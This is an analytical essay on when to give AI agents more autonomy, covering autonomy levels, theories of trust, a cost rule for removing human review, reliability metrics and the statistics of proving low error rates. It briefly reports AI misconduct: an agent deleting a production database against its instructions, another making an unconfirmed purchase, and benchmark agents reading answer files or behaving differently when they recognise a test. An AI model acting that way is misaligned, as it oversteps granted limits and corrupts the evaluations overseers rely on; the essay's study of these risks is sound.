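# When to trust AI agents with more autonomy: reliability, memory, audit and supervision

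## What is being decided when an agent is given more autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, usually many in a row, towards a goal someone has set. The tools might be a web browser, a command line, an email account or a company's payment system. A person can catch a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent that makes the same mistake may already have sent a payment by the time anyone notices. Whoever runs an agent therefore has to decide which of its actions a person will check first and which it may take alone.

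*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes some failures of AI agents. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a production database (the live data a business runs on) although its instructions forbade this. Operator, an OpenAI agent that works through a web browser, made a purchase without its user's confirmation. Both agents had looked capable in internal assessments.

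Nobody can answer the common question of whether to trust an agent without knowing what the agent is to do, what powers it has, who is watching and for how long.

### What a grant of autonomy has to fix

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without involvement from its user, who may be a person or another agent. Autonomy is therefore a choice, and it can vary while the agent's abilities stay the same. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a weak agent may have a lot of autonomy on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator but runs unmonitored in the background all day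 has low agency and high autonomy.

An agent's ability to do a job unaided does not settle whether anyone should let it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, describes an earlier scale by Morris and co-authors in which autonomy increases as systems become more capable. The scale may fairly describe what tends to happen, but it is a poor guide to what a company should permit.

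A hypothetical company uses an agent to handle refund requests. Its manager might let the agent refund $30 to the card used for the purchase, with a clerk approving each payment, for the next month. The same manager might refuse to let it send money in any amount to any bank account, without supervision and with no end date. The manager can make both decisions with the same opinion of the agent, because the two permissions differ in amount, destination, supervision and duration.

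Granting an agent autonomy means deciding which tasks it may do, with what permissions, under how much supervision, and until what review date. Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) similarly analyses trust as a three-place relation, in which A trusts B with some valued thing C. In her example, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. However kind his intentions, he has taken charge of more than the parents gave him. Baier thinks normal people pick up the cues that mark such limits, but a company would be unwise to count on an agent to do so, so it has to write the limits into the agent's permissions.

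The review date matters because the agent may change after the company makes its decision. The same problem arises in the proposal by Feng and co-authors for "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would state the maximum level of autonomy for an agent with a particular model, prompts, tools and operating environment. A change to any of these can invalidate the certificate. If the refund agent gains a tool that edits customer records, it can make mistakes that were impossible before and that the company's decision did not cover.

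### Five roles for the user

Scales of automation are much older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting a company's own agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlled undersea vehicles and to the SAE levels of driving automation. For agents, it adopts Feng and colleagues' five levels, each defined by the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies these levels to the invented refund agent.

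| User's role | How the work divides | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | A clerk handles each request and has the agent look up the order |
| Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks; the user can take over at any time | Clerk and agent share a queue, and the clerk keeps the disputed cases |
| Consultant | The agent leads and seeks the user's advice and preferences | The agent works through the queue and asks how to treat unusual cases |
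| Approver | The agent turns to the user only when blocked or when an action needs sign-off | The agent prepares each refund; the clerk approves or rejects it |
| Observer | The user can read the logs and shut the agent off | The agent pays refunds; the clerk watches |

(The labels can confuse anyone who has met the Morris scale, where "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI and come in the opposite order.)

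Much of the argument over autonomy concerns the last two rows, approver and observer, which can differ less than they appear to. A user who has stopped paying attention may approve whatever appears, which Feng and her co-authors call rubber stamping. A company can then believe that someone is reviewing the agent's actions when the approval step only delays them. Feng and her co-authors also compare an observer-level agent that can earn money on its own with an approver-level agent that needs one simple click from its user to do the same. The two carry similar risks.

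They write that the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, because small errors can compound over many steps with nobody to intervene. They allow exceptions where the material is so complex that a user's intervention makes the result worse, or where a closed environment keeps the agent's actions from affecting the outside world. Neither exception fits a refund agent very well.

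The company can usually have a clerk approve some of the agent's actions and not others. At the approver level, the user can name in advance which actions need approval, so the company could drop review for small refunds to the original card and keep it for everything else. It then has to decide separately for each class of action whether to require approval.

The weakest part of the scheme, to my mind's-eye test of the refund agent, is how it would assign a level.

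Feng and her co-authors suggest running an agent on test tasks with no help, then adding user involvement round by round until the agent passes some threshold. An agent that passes every task alone counts as observer-level. This measures how little help an agent needs on the tests, but it doesn't show how little help the agent should get, because an agent could pass every test task and still cause one ruinous failure in half a million real tasks.

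### Relying on something and trusting it

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will work. We rely on seat belts and lifts without supposing that they wish us well. For Baier, trust also means depending on another's good will, and she defines it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours, who set their clocks by his walks, relied on his habits. If he had slept in, they would have been disappointed but not let down by him. Similarly, we can keep relying on a shop for food after we stop trusting the people around us not to poison it, because we expect fear of the security guards to deter them.

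Baier's later Tanner Lectures, published as *Trust* (1991), apply more closely to agents. She describes trust as an alternative to vigilance: you give someone discretion over how to look after your interests and wait a while before asking them to account for what they did. A company that stops reviewing refunds gives its agent this kind of discretion and checks the results later. But Baier also insists that trustworthiness is more than mechanical dependability, and mechanical dependability is a large part of what a company wants from a refund agent.

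Management researchers use a definition that is easier to apply at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. This willingness depends partly on the truster's general inclination to trust and partly on three judgements about the other party: its ability in the relevant domain, its benevolence towards the truster, and its integrity, meaning that it keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable. The model treats these judgements, trust itself, and the risks people take because they trust as three separate things.

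The concept of ability applies fairly easily to an agent, since the company can count correct refunds. Integrity roughly corresponds to whether the agent keeps to its rules when breaking them would finish the job faster. Benevolence is harder to apply, because the company can observe whether the agent's actions serve customers, but that doesn't by itself show that the agent cares about them.

Engineers who study automation mostly set that argument aside and ask whether people's trust fits the machine. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do, an idea that *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) traces to work by Muir in 1987. The standard account, *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), describes two ways reliance can go wrong. Misuse is relying on automation where its critical assumptions do not hold, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. In a textbook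 case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in after an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground.

Lee and See add that reliance is often a matter of degree, since automation can combine many modes. They also explain that trust guides people when a system is too complex, or its situation too unpredictable, for them to understand it completely. That describes present-day agents fairly well. More trust is therefore not a goal in itself, since a poor agent should be trusted only a little.

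### Can anyone trust an AI?

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI. In *In AI We Trust*, Ryan (2020) argues against the European Commission's expert group on AI, which wanted trust to extend to the technology as well as to the people behind it. He compares three accounts of trust, all of which involve confidence in the other party, belief in its competence, and vulnerability to what it does. The rational account requires nothing more, and trust amounts to a prediction. The affective account also requires the trusted party to act from goodwill, motivated by the thought that someone is counting on it. The normative account requires the trusted party to do what it ought to do and to be something that can properly be blamed when it does not.

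Ryan grants that AI can satisfy the rational account but denies that this account describes trust. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. His behaviour so far makes him predictable, and the staff may rely on it, but they would be wrong to call him trustworthy. Ryan argues that AI fails the other two accounts because it feels nothing about the people who rely on it and cannot bear moral responsibility. When an AI fails us, the fitting response is disappointment, as with a broken lift. He also worries that calling AI trustworthy lets its developers and users avoid responsibility.

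Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, reply to the argument that AI cannot be trusted because trust requires motives or good will, which AI lacks. They accept that the conclusion follows from those premises. They are also dissatisfied with the main alternative, which bases trust purely on evidence about performance. In a version by Ferrario and co-authors, a physician relies on a medical system while updating beliefs about how well it works, and starts to trust it when they stop monitoring it but continue to rely on it. Critics can fairly question whether relying on a system without monitoring it is trust or still only reliance.

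Zanotti and his co-authors think that swapping definitions will not settle this, because philosophers do not agree on which relationships count as trust. They ask what the notion of trustworthy AI is useful for. Their main example is software that detects skin cancer. Such software can match doctors in testing and still do markedly worse on dark skin, give no reasons for its diagnoses, and leave it unclear who is responsible for a wrong one. They want a word that covers both reliability and these ethical matters, so they propose a distinct kind of trust for AI. As with trust between people, reliability is necessary but not sufficient, and the person trusting is exposed to risk.

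This is a reasonable defence of using the word "trust", but perhaps of nothing more. A company could demand reliability, fairness and a named responsible person without calling the combination trust, and Zanotti and his co-authors concede that a different notion could be used. The argument continues, and *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) reports both the charge that trusting AI is a category mistake and the more common view that taking an AI's medical advice involves more than relying on a boat to float.

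On Ryan's view, the company needs a record of the refund agent's past performance to justify relying on it, and separate grounds for trusting the people who built and run it. However many refunds the agent gets right, relying on it would not become trust, because the agent lacks feeling and moral responsibility. Zanotti and his co-authors would start from the same record, then ask whether wrongful refusals fall more heavily on some customers than others, whether anyone can find out why the agent refused a request, and what human oversight remains. If oversight is part of what makes a system trustworthy, a company that removes the human reviewer loses some of its evidence for trusting the agent and should put something in its place.

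Both sides would have the company collect much the same evidence, so it can decide about the reviewer without first settling whether machines have motives. But the good conduct of the employer in Potter's example depends on the sanctions, so his staff can learn little from his record under them about how he would behave without them. An agent's record under review has the same weakness if its conduct depends in any way on the review.

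### When removing review pays

Suppose the company knows how often its agent makes two kinds of error. A routine error is frequent, inexpensive and usually reversible, such as paying a refund to someone who was not owed one. A severe error is rare but very costly or irreversible, such as exposing the payment records of thousands of customers. Let *p* and *q* be the rates of routine and severe errors per request, and *L* and *S* their costs. Let *r* be the cost of reviewing one request, and *c* the catch rate, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer stops.

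With review, each request costs the company *r* plus the harm that slips past the reviewer, (1 − *c*)(*pL* + *qS*). Without review it costs *pL* + *qS*. Subtracting one from the other gives the condition under which removing review is cheaper:

**r > p·c·L + q·c·S**

The review cost saved must exceed the harm that review would have stopped. Errors the reviewer would have missed anyway cancel out.

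In this invented example, the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a day, and review costs *r* = $2 per request. A routine error costs *L* = $200, a severe one costs *S* = $1,000,000, and the reviewer catches half of each kind, so *c* = 0.5. The condition becomes 2 > 100*p* + 500,000*q*. If the company allots $1 of the $2 to each kind of error, 100*p* and 500,000*q* must each stay below 1, so *p* must be below 1% and *q* below 2 in a million.

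At 1,000 requests a day, the first limit allows just under ten routine errors a day. The second allows less than one severe error every 500 days, and the company would have to observe very many requests to show that its agent meets it.

The company doesn't have to split the allowance evenly between routine and severe errors. It could tolerate up to 3 severe errors in a million with a routine error rate of 0.5%, but none at 2%. The rule can also support removing the reviewer. If the agent made one routine error in 10,000 requests and no severe errors, keeping the reviewer would mean spending $2,000 a day to prevent $10 of harm, which is disuse in Lee and See's sense.

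If the reviewer catches only a tenth of errors, the limits loosen to 5% and 10 in a million, although the agent is no better than before. They loosen because the review is worth less, so the sensible response may be to improve the review. The rule also doesn't determine whether to use the agent at all, because it only compares the agent with a reviewer to the same agent without one. At the two limits, each request costs the company $4 in review and errors, with or without a reviewer. If a clerk could do the whole job for less than that, with no more errors, the company should not be using the agent.

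Rabanser and colleagues base their safety score on a standard measure of risk, the chance of a failure multiplied by its severity. They leave that score out of their overall reliability average because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% can look fine on average. Similarly, a company with $500,000 in the bank cannot treat a one-off loss of $1,000,000 as a charge of $1 or $2 per request. It may want a fixed ceiling on *q*, however much it would save on review.

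### Who bears the harm, and who answers for it

The rule doesn't distinguish between the company's losses and other people's. The company saves the $2, but a customer whose refund the agent wrongly refuses may lose $200. If the company counts only its own losses, that error costs it nothing. If half of the routine errors are of this kind, the company's average *L* falls to $100 and the limit on *p* doubles to 2%, only because the customers' losses were left out. Counting everyone's losses corrects the limit, but it does not give the customers a say. Ryan points out that people who never chose to delegate anything to AI are still vulnerable to it. For example, a customer whose payment details leak did not agree to take that risk so that the company could save on clerks.

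Ryan argues that responsibility for harm stays with those who develop, deploy and use the system, however independently it acts. He finds it absurd that a carmaker might deny responsibility for a crash because the car made its own decisions. In practice, it can be difficult to work out which of those people is responsible. A policy brief from interface, a European technology policy organisation, describes a "many hands" problem, in which different parties develop, integrate and deploy an agent, and adds that it is hard to show afterwards that a particular harm was preventable. It offers a parallel in the UK's Automated Vehicles Act, under which liability moves from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy.

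The refund company in this example has no such statute. While a clerk approved every payment, the company at least knew who was responsible for a wrong refund. When it removes the clerk to give the agent more autonomy, it should specify who takes over that responsibility and whether that person has the power to stop the agent.

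## Measuring how reliable an agent is

To apply its rule, the refund company needs to know the rate of routine errors and the rate of severe ones. Most tests of agents report only the average success rate, the share of test tasks an agent completes correctly.

A score of 99% would not show whether the refund agent is within the company's error limits. If every failure is a refund paid to someone who was not owed it, the agent is right at the limit for routine errors. But if one failure in a hundred exposes customers' payment records, the agent makes 100 severe errors per million requests, fifty times the limit for such errors.

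An average also doesn't show which tasks an agent fails. If an agent always fails on orders paid partly by gift card, the company can easily work around the problem by sending those orders to a clerk and leaving the rest to the agent. If the failures are random, the company can't tell in advance which orders need a clerk.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton took four dimensions of reliability from practice in aviation, nuclear power and the car industry. Consistency means getting the same results when the same task is repeated. Robustness means performance holds up when conditions change. Predictability is the agent's ability to recognise when it is likely to fail, and safety concerns how much harm its failures do. They measure these with twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

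### Repeating the task and changing the conditions

To measure outcome consistency, the researchers run a task several times and record the share of runs that succeed, *x*. The score for that task is

**outcome consistency = (2*x* − 1)²**

and they average it over all tasks. A task that the agent solves in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. Three out of five scores 0.04. Five out of five scores 1, and so does zero out of five, since an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The metric therefore means little without the success rate beside it.

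Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund request in three out of five attempts and denies it in the other two. Two customers in the same position could get opposite answers, which may expose the airline to legal claims as well as complaints.

The formula corrects an earlier version that gave zero to every task with mixed results, however lopsided, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website where the group keeps its results. With only five runs, however, luck can look like consistency under the new formula. An agent that succeeded or failed on the toss of a fair coin would sometimes come out 5–0 or 4–1, and would score 0.2 on average, so a score of 0.7 is somewhat less impressive than it looks.

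Three more metrics cover how the agent gets to its result. Two compare its actions across runs, one by the kinds of action it takes and the other by their order. The third compares costs, because an agent that uses 1,000 tokens (the chunks of text that AI companies charge for) on one run and 50,000 on another run of the same task is hard to budget for. A company that must audit its refunds will want high scores on these metrics, because it wants the agent to take the same steps every time, but someone using an agent to brainstorm will not.

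The researchers measure robustness by dividing the agent's success rate under changed conditions by its normal success rate, and cap the result at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9. They make three kinds of change: faults in the agent's tools, such as a search that times out; harmless changes to its environment, such as a new date format; and rewordings that keep the meaning of the instructions, such as "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription". Because the score is relative to the agent's normal success rate, an agent that fails most tasks can still score highly. The least accurate agent on Princeton's leaderboard completes 16.7% of its tasks and scores a perfect 1.00 for robustness to faults.

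### An agent's confidence in its own work

If an agent could identify its doubtful decisions, the company could send only those to a clerk. To test whether it can, Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent after each task how confident it is that it succeeded, then compare its answers with the results in two ways.

Calibration is whether the stated confidence matches the success rate. The researchers group the tasks by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual success in each group, and weight each gap by the group's share of all tasks:

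**calibration = 1 − Σ (*n* ÷ *N*) × |confidence − success rate|**

Here *n* is the number of tasks in the group and *N* is the total number of tasks. An agent that reports 90% confidence every time and succeeds 55% of the time scores 1 − 0.35 = 0.65.

Discrimination is whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers take every possible pair of one success and one failure, and count the pairs in which the success had the higher confidence:

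**discrimination = correctly ordered pairs ÷ all success–failure pairs**

Random confidence scores give about 0.5. (A third metric, the Brier score, is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. It rewards calibration and discrimination together, and the researchers use it as their overall score for predictability.)

An agent's confidence scores can be well calibrated and still not help a clerk decide what to check. If the refund agent reported 99% confidence on every request and was right 99% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but the clerk couldn't tell where to look for the ten errors in a day's 1,000 requests. If eight of those errors instead fell among the 50 requests on which the agent was least confident, reviewing those 50 would cost $100 a day, and a clerk who catches half of the errors in the requests they review would stop four. Reviewing all 1,000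 would cost $2,000 and stop five. For a company that wants to cut back on review, discrimination, meaning how well confidence separates correct decisions from errors, is probably more valuable than calibration.

### Scoring harm

For safety, the researchers first write down rules for the agent, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing a booking. A second AI model then reads the record of each task and marks violations as low, medium or high in severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Compliance is the share of tasks with no violation. The formula for the safety score is:

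**safety = 1 − (violation rate × average severity of violations)**

Rabanser and colleagues leave this score out of their overall average and treat any decline in it as a hard constraint, so good consistency cannot make up for a decline.

But the safety score is also an average, so it can hide a rare catastrophe. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in four out of 1,000 tasks scores 0.999, and so does an agent that commits a high-severity violation in one out of 1,000. At the refund company's costs, the first agent's errors cost 80 cents per request on average, and the second agent's cost $1,000. The scale treats the worst violation as four times as bad as the mildest, but the company's severe error costs 5,000 times as much as a routine one. The company would do better to count the two kinds of error separately and apply its own costs.

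*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that this pattern of mostly benign failures and a few catastrophic ones is common among agents. It recommends also evaluating recoverability and governability in systems that act on the outside world or retain memory. Recoverability matters a good deal for refunds, because a company can sometimes reclaim a wrong payment but cannot take back leaked payment records.

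### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs in two ways, and the results can be wildly different. One measure, pass@k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at least once in *k* tries. The other, pass^k, is the chance that it succeeds in all *k*. If each try succeeds independently with probability *x*, then

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − *x*)ᵏ and pass^k = *x*ᵏ**

If an agent has an 80% chance of succeeding on each try, it succeeds at least once in five tries 99.97% of the time and in all five 33% of the time.

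The gap between the two measures depends on the kind of failure. An agent that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never solves the others scores 80% on both.

A programmer with a good set of automatic tests can let an agent try five times and keep a version that passes, so pass@k is a fair guide to the agent's usefulness. A refund agent can't retry this way because each attempt moves money. If it makes routine errors on 1% of requests, which is the company's limit, it has a 37% chance of handling 100 requests in a row without one.

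### What the Princeton experiment found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, the agent provides customer service to a simulated customer and can issue refunds or change bookings. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

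Each agent attempted each task five times. Where a model supported it, the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the output, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences on busy servers. They also used another model to write five paraphrases of each task's instructions, injected tool faults with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the tools and their data.

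Calibration and compliance improved noticeably in the newer models, but consistency barely improved. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Most models coped well with broken tools and altered formats, but rewording the instructions without changing their meaning could still make many of them perform worse. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to do a task.

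On τ-bench the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund, which is not encouraging for the refund company. High-severity violations were rare.

Success rates on the leaderboard range from 16.7% to 80.0%, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability also improves less when measured by its shortfall from a perfect score, which drops by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13, while the failure rate drops by about three quarters. The most accurate agent has a discrimination score of only 0.54, which means its confidence is almost no help in identifying the 20% of tasks it fails.

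In late November 2026, the tracker still had no results for models newer than those in the paper, the newest of which were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Princeton had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8. Later models may do better, but the last update gives some reason to doubt that they will have closed the gap. The models it added were much more accurate than their predecessors but gained little reliability on τ-bench, and on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor.

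The study is narrow, as Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge. It covers two benchmarks, with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each. Safety violations were judged by an AI model, which can make mistakes. The researchers turned off randomness, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in practice. They also left out deliberate attacks, which a company that hands out money can expect.

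Benchmarks can also leak information to the agents being tested. When Princeton audited its GAIA set-up, it found that agents could open a file containing the answers, and that many had gone straight to copies of the answers online. File paths also revealed the benchmark's name, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. The group has since fixed these leaks.

### How long a task can an agent finish?

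The best-known measure of agents' progress is the 50% time horizon, which does not measure consistency. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports it in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled human. It runs an agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve of the agent's success rate against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

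A 27-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take people about 27 hours. Agents usually finish much faster than people do, and the figure doesn't show that anyone can leave the agent alone for 27 hours.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, November 2026) reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks.

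Half the time is a low standard for work that nobody checks. To get from there to a higher one, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose a task is a long series of steps, any of which could end the attempt, and the risk of failure per minute of human working time never changes. This constant risk is a constant hazard rate, and under it success decays with task length as a radioactive material decays with time. The 50% horizon, *h*, is the half-life:

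**chance of success on a task of length *t* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)**

Under this model, the longest task an agent can do with success rate *x* is *h* × log₂(1/*x*). An agent that can do half of all 27-hour tasks would be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about 8.7 hours, and 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 23 minutes.

### Testing the constant hazard

METR also publishes 80% horizons, so the first of those predictions can be checked. Wikipedia's article *METR* lists the figures up to February 2026. The third column below shows the result of applying Ord's model to the second column.

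| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon if the hazard is constant | 80% horizon METR published |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 39 min | 24 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 9 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 43 min | 42 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 h 34 min | 2 h 7 min | 55 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 10 min |

The constant-hazard model overestimates the 80% horizon in every case, by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.3. It implies that 80% horizons are about three times shorter than 50% horizons, but METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), had already found them to be four to six times shorter. If the ratio for Opus 4.6 also held for an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, its 80% horizon would be about 2 hours 40 minutes rather than the 8.7 hours the model predicts.

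Ord has since changed his mind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) quotes his conclusion that agents' hazard rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", and cites work by Hamilton whose fitted curves also suggest a decline. On that reading, the risk of failure is highest early in a task, and an agent that gets through that part is fairly safe to leave alone.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* argues that the data cannot establish that an agent's hazard declines during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and the rest are easy, with a half-life of 100 hours. Average success falls by 25% as task length goes from zero to one hour, but by less than 1% between ten hours and eleven, because the agent is already failing nearly all the hard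 tasks by then.

METR's data suggest that differences between tasks account for much of the variation in an agent's success. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had had an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded six times out of six on only about one task in 64. This pattern is more useful to a company granting autonomy than a random 50% success rate would be, because the company may be able to find out which tasks an agent can do and restrict it to those.

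### What the horizon leaves out

METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, including very short ones, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The 23-minute figure is therefore an extrapolation, and it comes from a statistical model whose predictions are already wrong at 80% reliability. If we instead use METR's type of curve, with the steepness implied by the Opus 4.6 figures, an agent with a 27-hour horizon at 50% reliability would reach 99% only on tasks of about 43 seconds. I wouldn't take either number seriously as a forecast.

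Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. This is a further problem with relying on the short end of the curve, because shortening an agent's jobs within that range may do very little to make it more reliable.

Even the 50% time horizons are rough estimates. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The trend across models is more reliable than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%.

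The tasks are also cleaner than most work, because they are self-contained and a computer can check whether the agent succeeded. METR says that agents do worse on messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use agents internally. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison is rough, since Naam inferred the benchmark-based estimates from a general index of model capability. Some of the tasks that staff gave the agents may also have been impossible, though a great many would have to be to explain a factor of 33.

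None of this helps the refund company much. A refund might take a clerk a few minutes, and METR would regard 1,000 of them as one short task done 1,000 times. The company needs to know whether its agent gets such tasks right more than 99% of the time, and METR cannot measure reliability that high. The company would learn far more by running the agent repeatedly on its own past refund requests.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

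A model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, and it would be perfectly calibrated if it always reported complete confidence. One might conclude that developers don't need to measure reliability separately and should simply keep making models more capable.

Rabanser and colleagues accept this for a perfect model but reply that no current model is close to perfect on realistic tasks. Imperfect agents with the same success rate can be very different to work with. On their leaderboard, for example, two agents each complete about 50% of their tasks, but one scores 0.55 for outcome consistency and the other 0.67.

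The trend in time horizons makes the objection stronger than this reply allows. METR's 2025 paper found that 80% horizons were doubling about as fast as 50% horizons, and METR expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, reliability on any given task will keep improving as agents become more capable, though higher levels will take longer to reach. Assuming Opus 4.6's ratio between 50% and 80% horizons and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best agents would reach 80% success in about a year on tasks they now complete half the time. Reaching 99% would take nearly two years if the hazard rate is constant, and more than three with the type of curve METR uses. A company might reasonably decide to wait for that improvement.

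Waiting helps less with severe errors. An agent that handled 99.999% of requests correctly would still fail ten times in a million, and if three of those failures leaked payment records, it would exceed the company's limit of two. The Princeton researchers ran each agent 955 times under normal conditions, which is less than one day's work for the refund agent. A failure that rare would almost certainly not have shown up in those runs.

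## How much evidence is enough

An agent could make no severe errors in Princeton's 955 runs and still have a severe error rate more than a thousand times the refund company's limit.

### The rule of three

Suppose an agent fails on each request with probability *f*, and that the outcome of one request has no bearing on the next. Its chance of handling *n* requests without a failure is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. If *f* is high, a long clean run would be surprising. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a clean run of that length would happen only one time in 20:

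**(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *f*, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so

***f* ≈ 3/*n***

By the rule of three, if an agent completes *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its true failure rate is 3/*n*. If the rate were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs would be less than one in 20. After 955 runs without a failure, the bound is 0.31%, or about 3,100 failures per million runs.

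Errors raise the upper bound on the agent's true error rate. If the agent makes three errors in 1,000 requests, the observed rate is 0.3%, but the company can rule out only rates above about 0.8%. The table applies the same calculation to the refund company's two limits, at 1,000 requests a day.

| Failures seen | Upper bound after 1,000 requests | Requests needed to show a rate below 1% | Time needed to show a rate below 2 in a million |
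|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 300 | 4.1 years |
| 1 | 0.5% | 470 | 6.5 years |
| 2 | 0.6% | 630 | 8.6 years |
| 3 | 0.8% | 780 | 10.6 years |

The company can therefore check in a day whether the agent meets the limit on routine errors. To check the limit on severe errors, it needs 1.5 million requests with no severe error. Reviewing them at $2 each would cost $3 million, and collecting them would take four years, longer than most companies will keep the same model. Testing can show that an agent is reliable in routine work but mostly can't rule out severe errors.

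A good agent can also fail the 300-request test. If its routine error rate is 0.5%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of handling 300 requests without an error. The company could instead test 2,000 requests and accept up to 12 errors. Bad agents would be no more likely to pass that test, and the same good agent would pass it 79% of the time. An agent whose severe error rate is half the limit also has a 22% chance of passing its four-year test, but a longer test would hardly be practical.

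### Two results from 1993

Engineers ran into this problem with software that controls dangerous machines. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a program would run for an average of ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before it failed. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure.

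Developers usually repair a program when it fails, and reliability growth models are meant to predict its failure rate from the improvement so far. Butler and Finelli applied one to a program that failed on 98% of inputs after one repair and on less than 0.1% after six. On that trend, the program would meet a target failure rate of one in a billion after 23 repairs. But the 23rd bug would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

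The refund company would face a milder version of this if it rewrote its agent's instructions after every mistake. It would find the frequent errors first. Later errors would take longer to find, and fixing each one would improve the agent less. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) say in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the only way to be confident a fix has not introduced a fault is to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

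They also worked out what to expect of a program that has never failed. Suppose an observer starts with no view about the failure rate and watches the program run for a time *t*₀ without a failure. Then

**chance of running for a further time *t* without failure = *t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)**

A system that has run for some time without a failure has a one-half chance of running for the same length of time again without one. After 300 days without a leak of payment records, the refund company could put the chance of no leak at one half for the next 300 days and one in six for the next 1,500.

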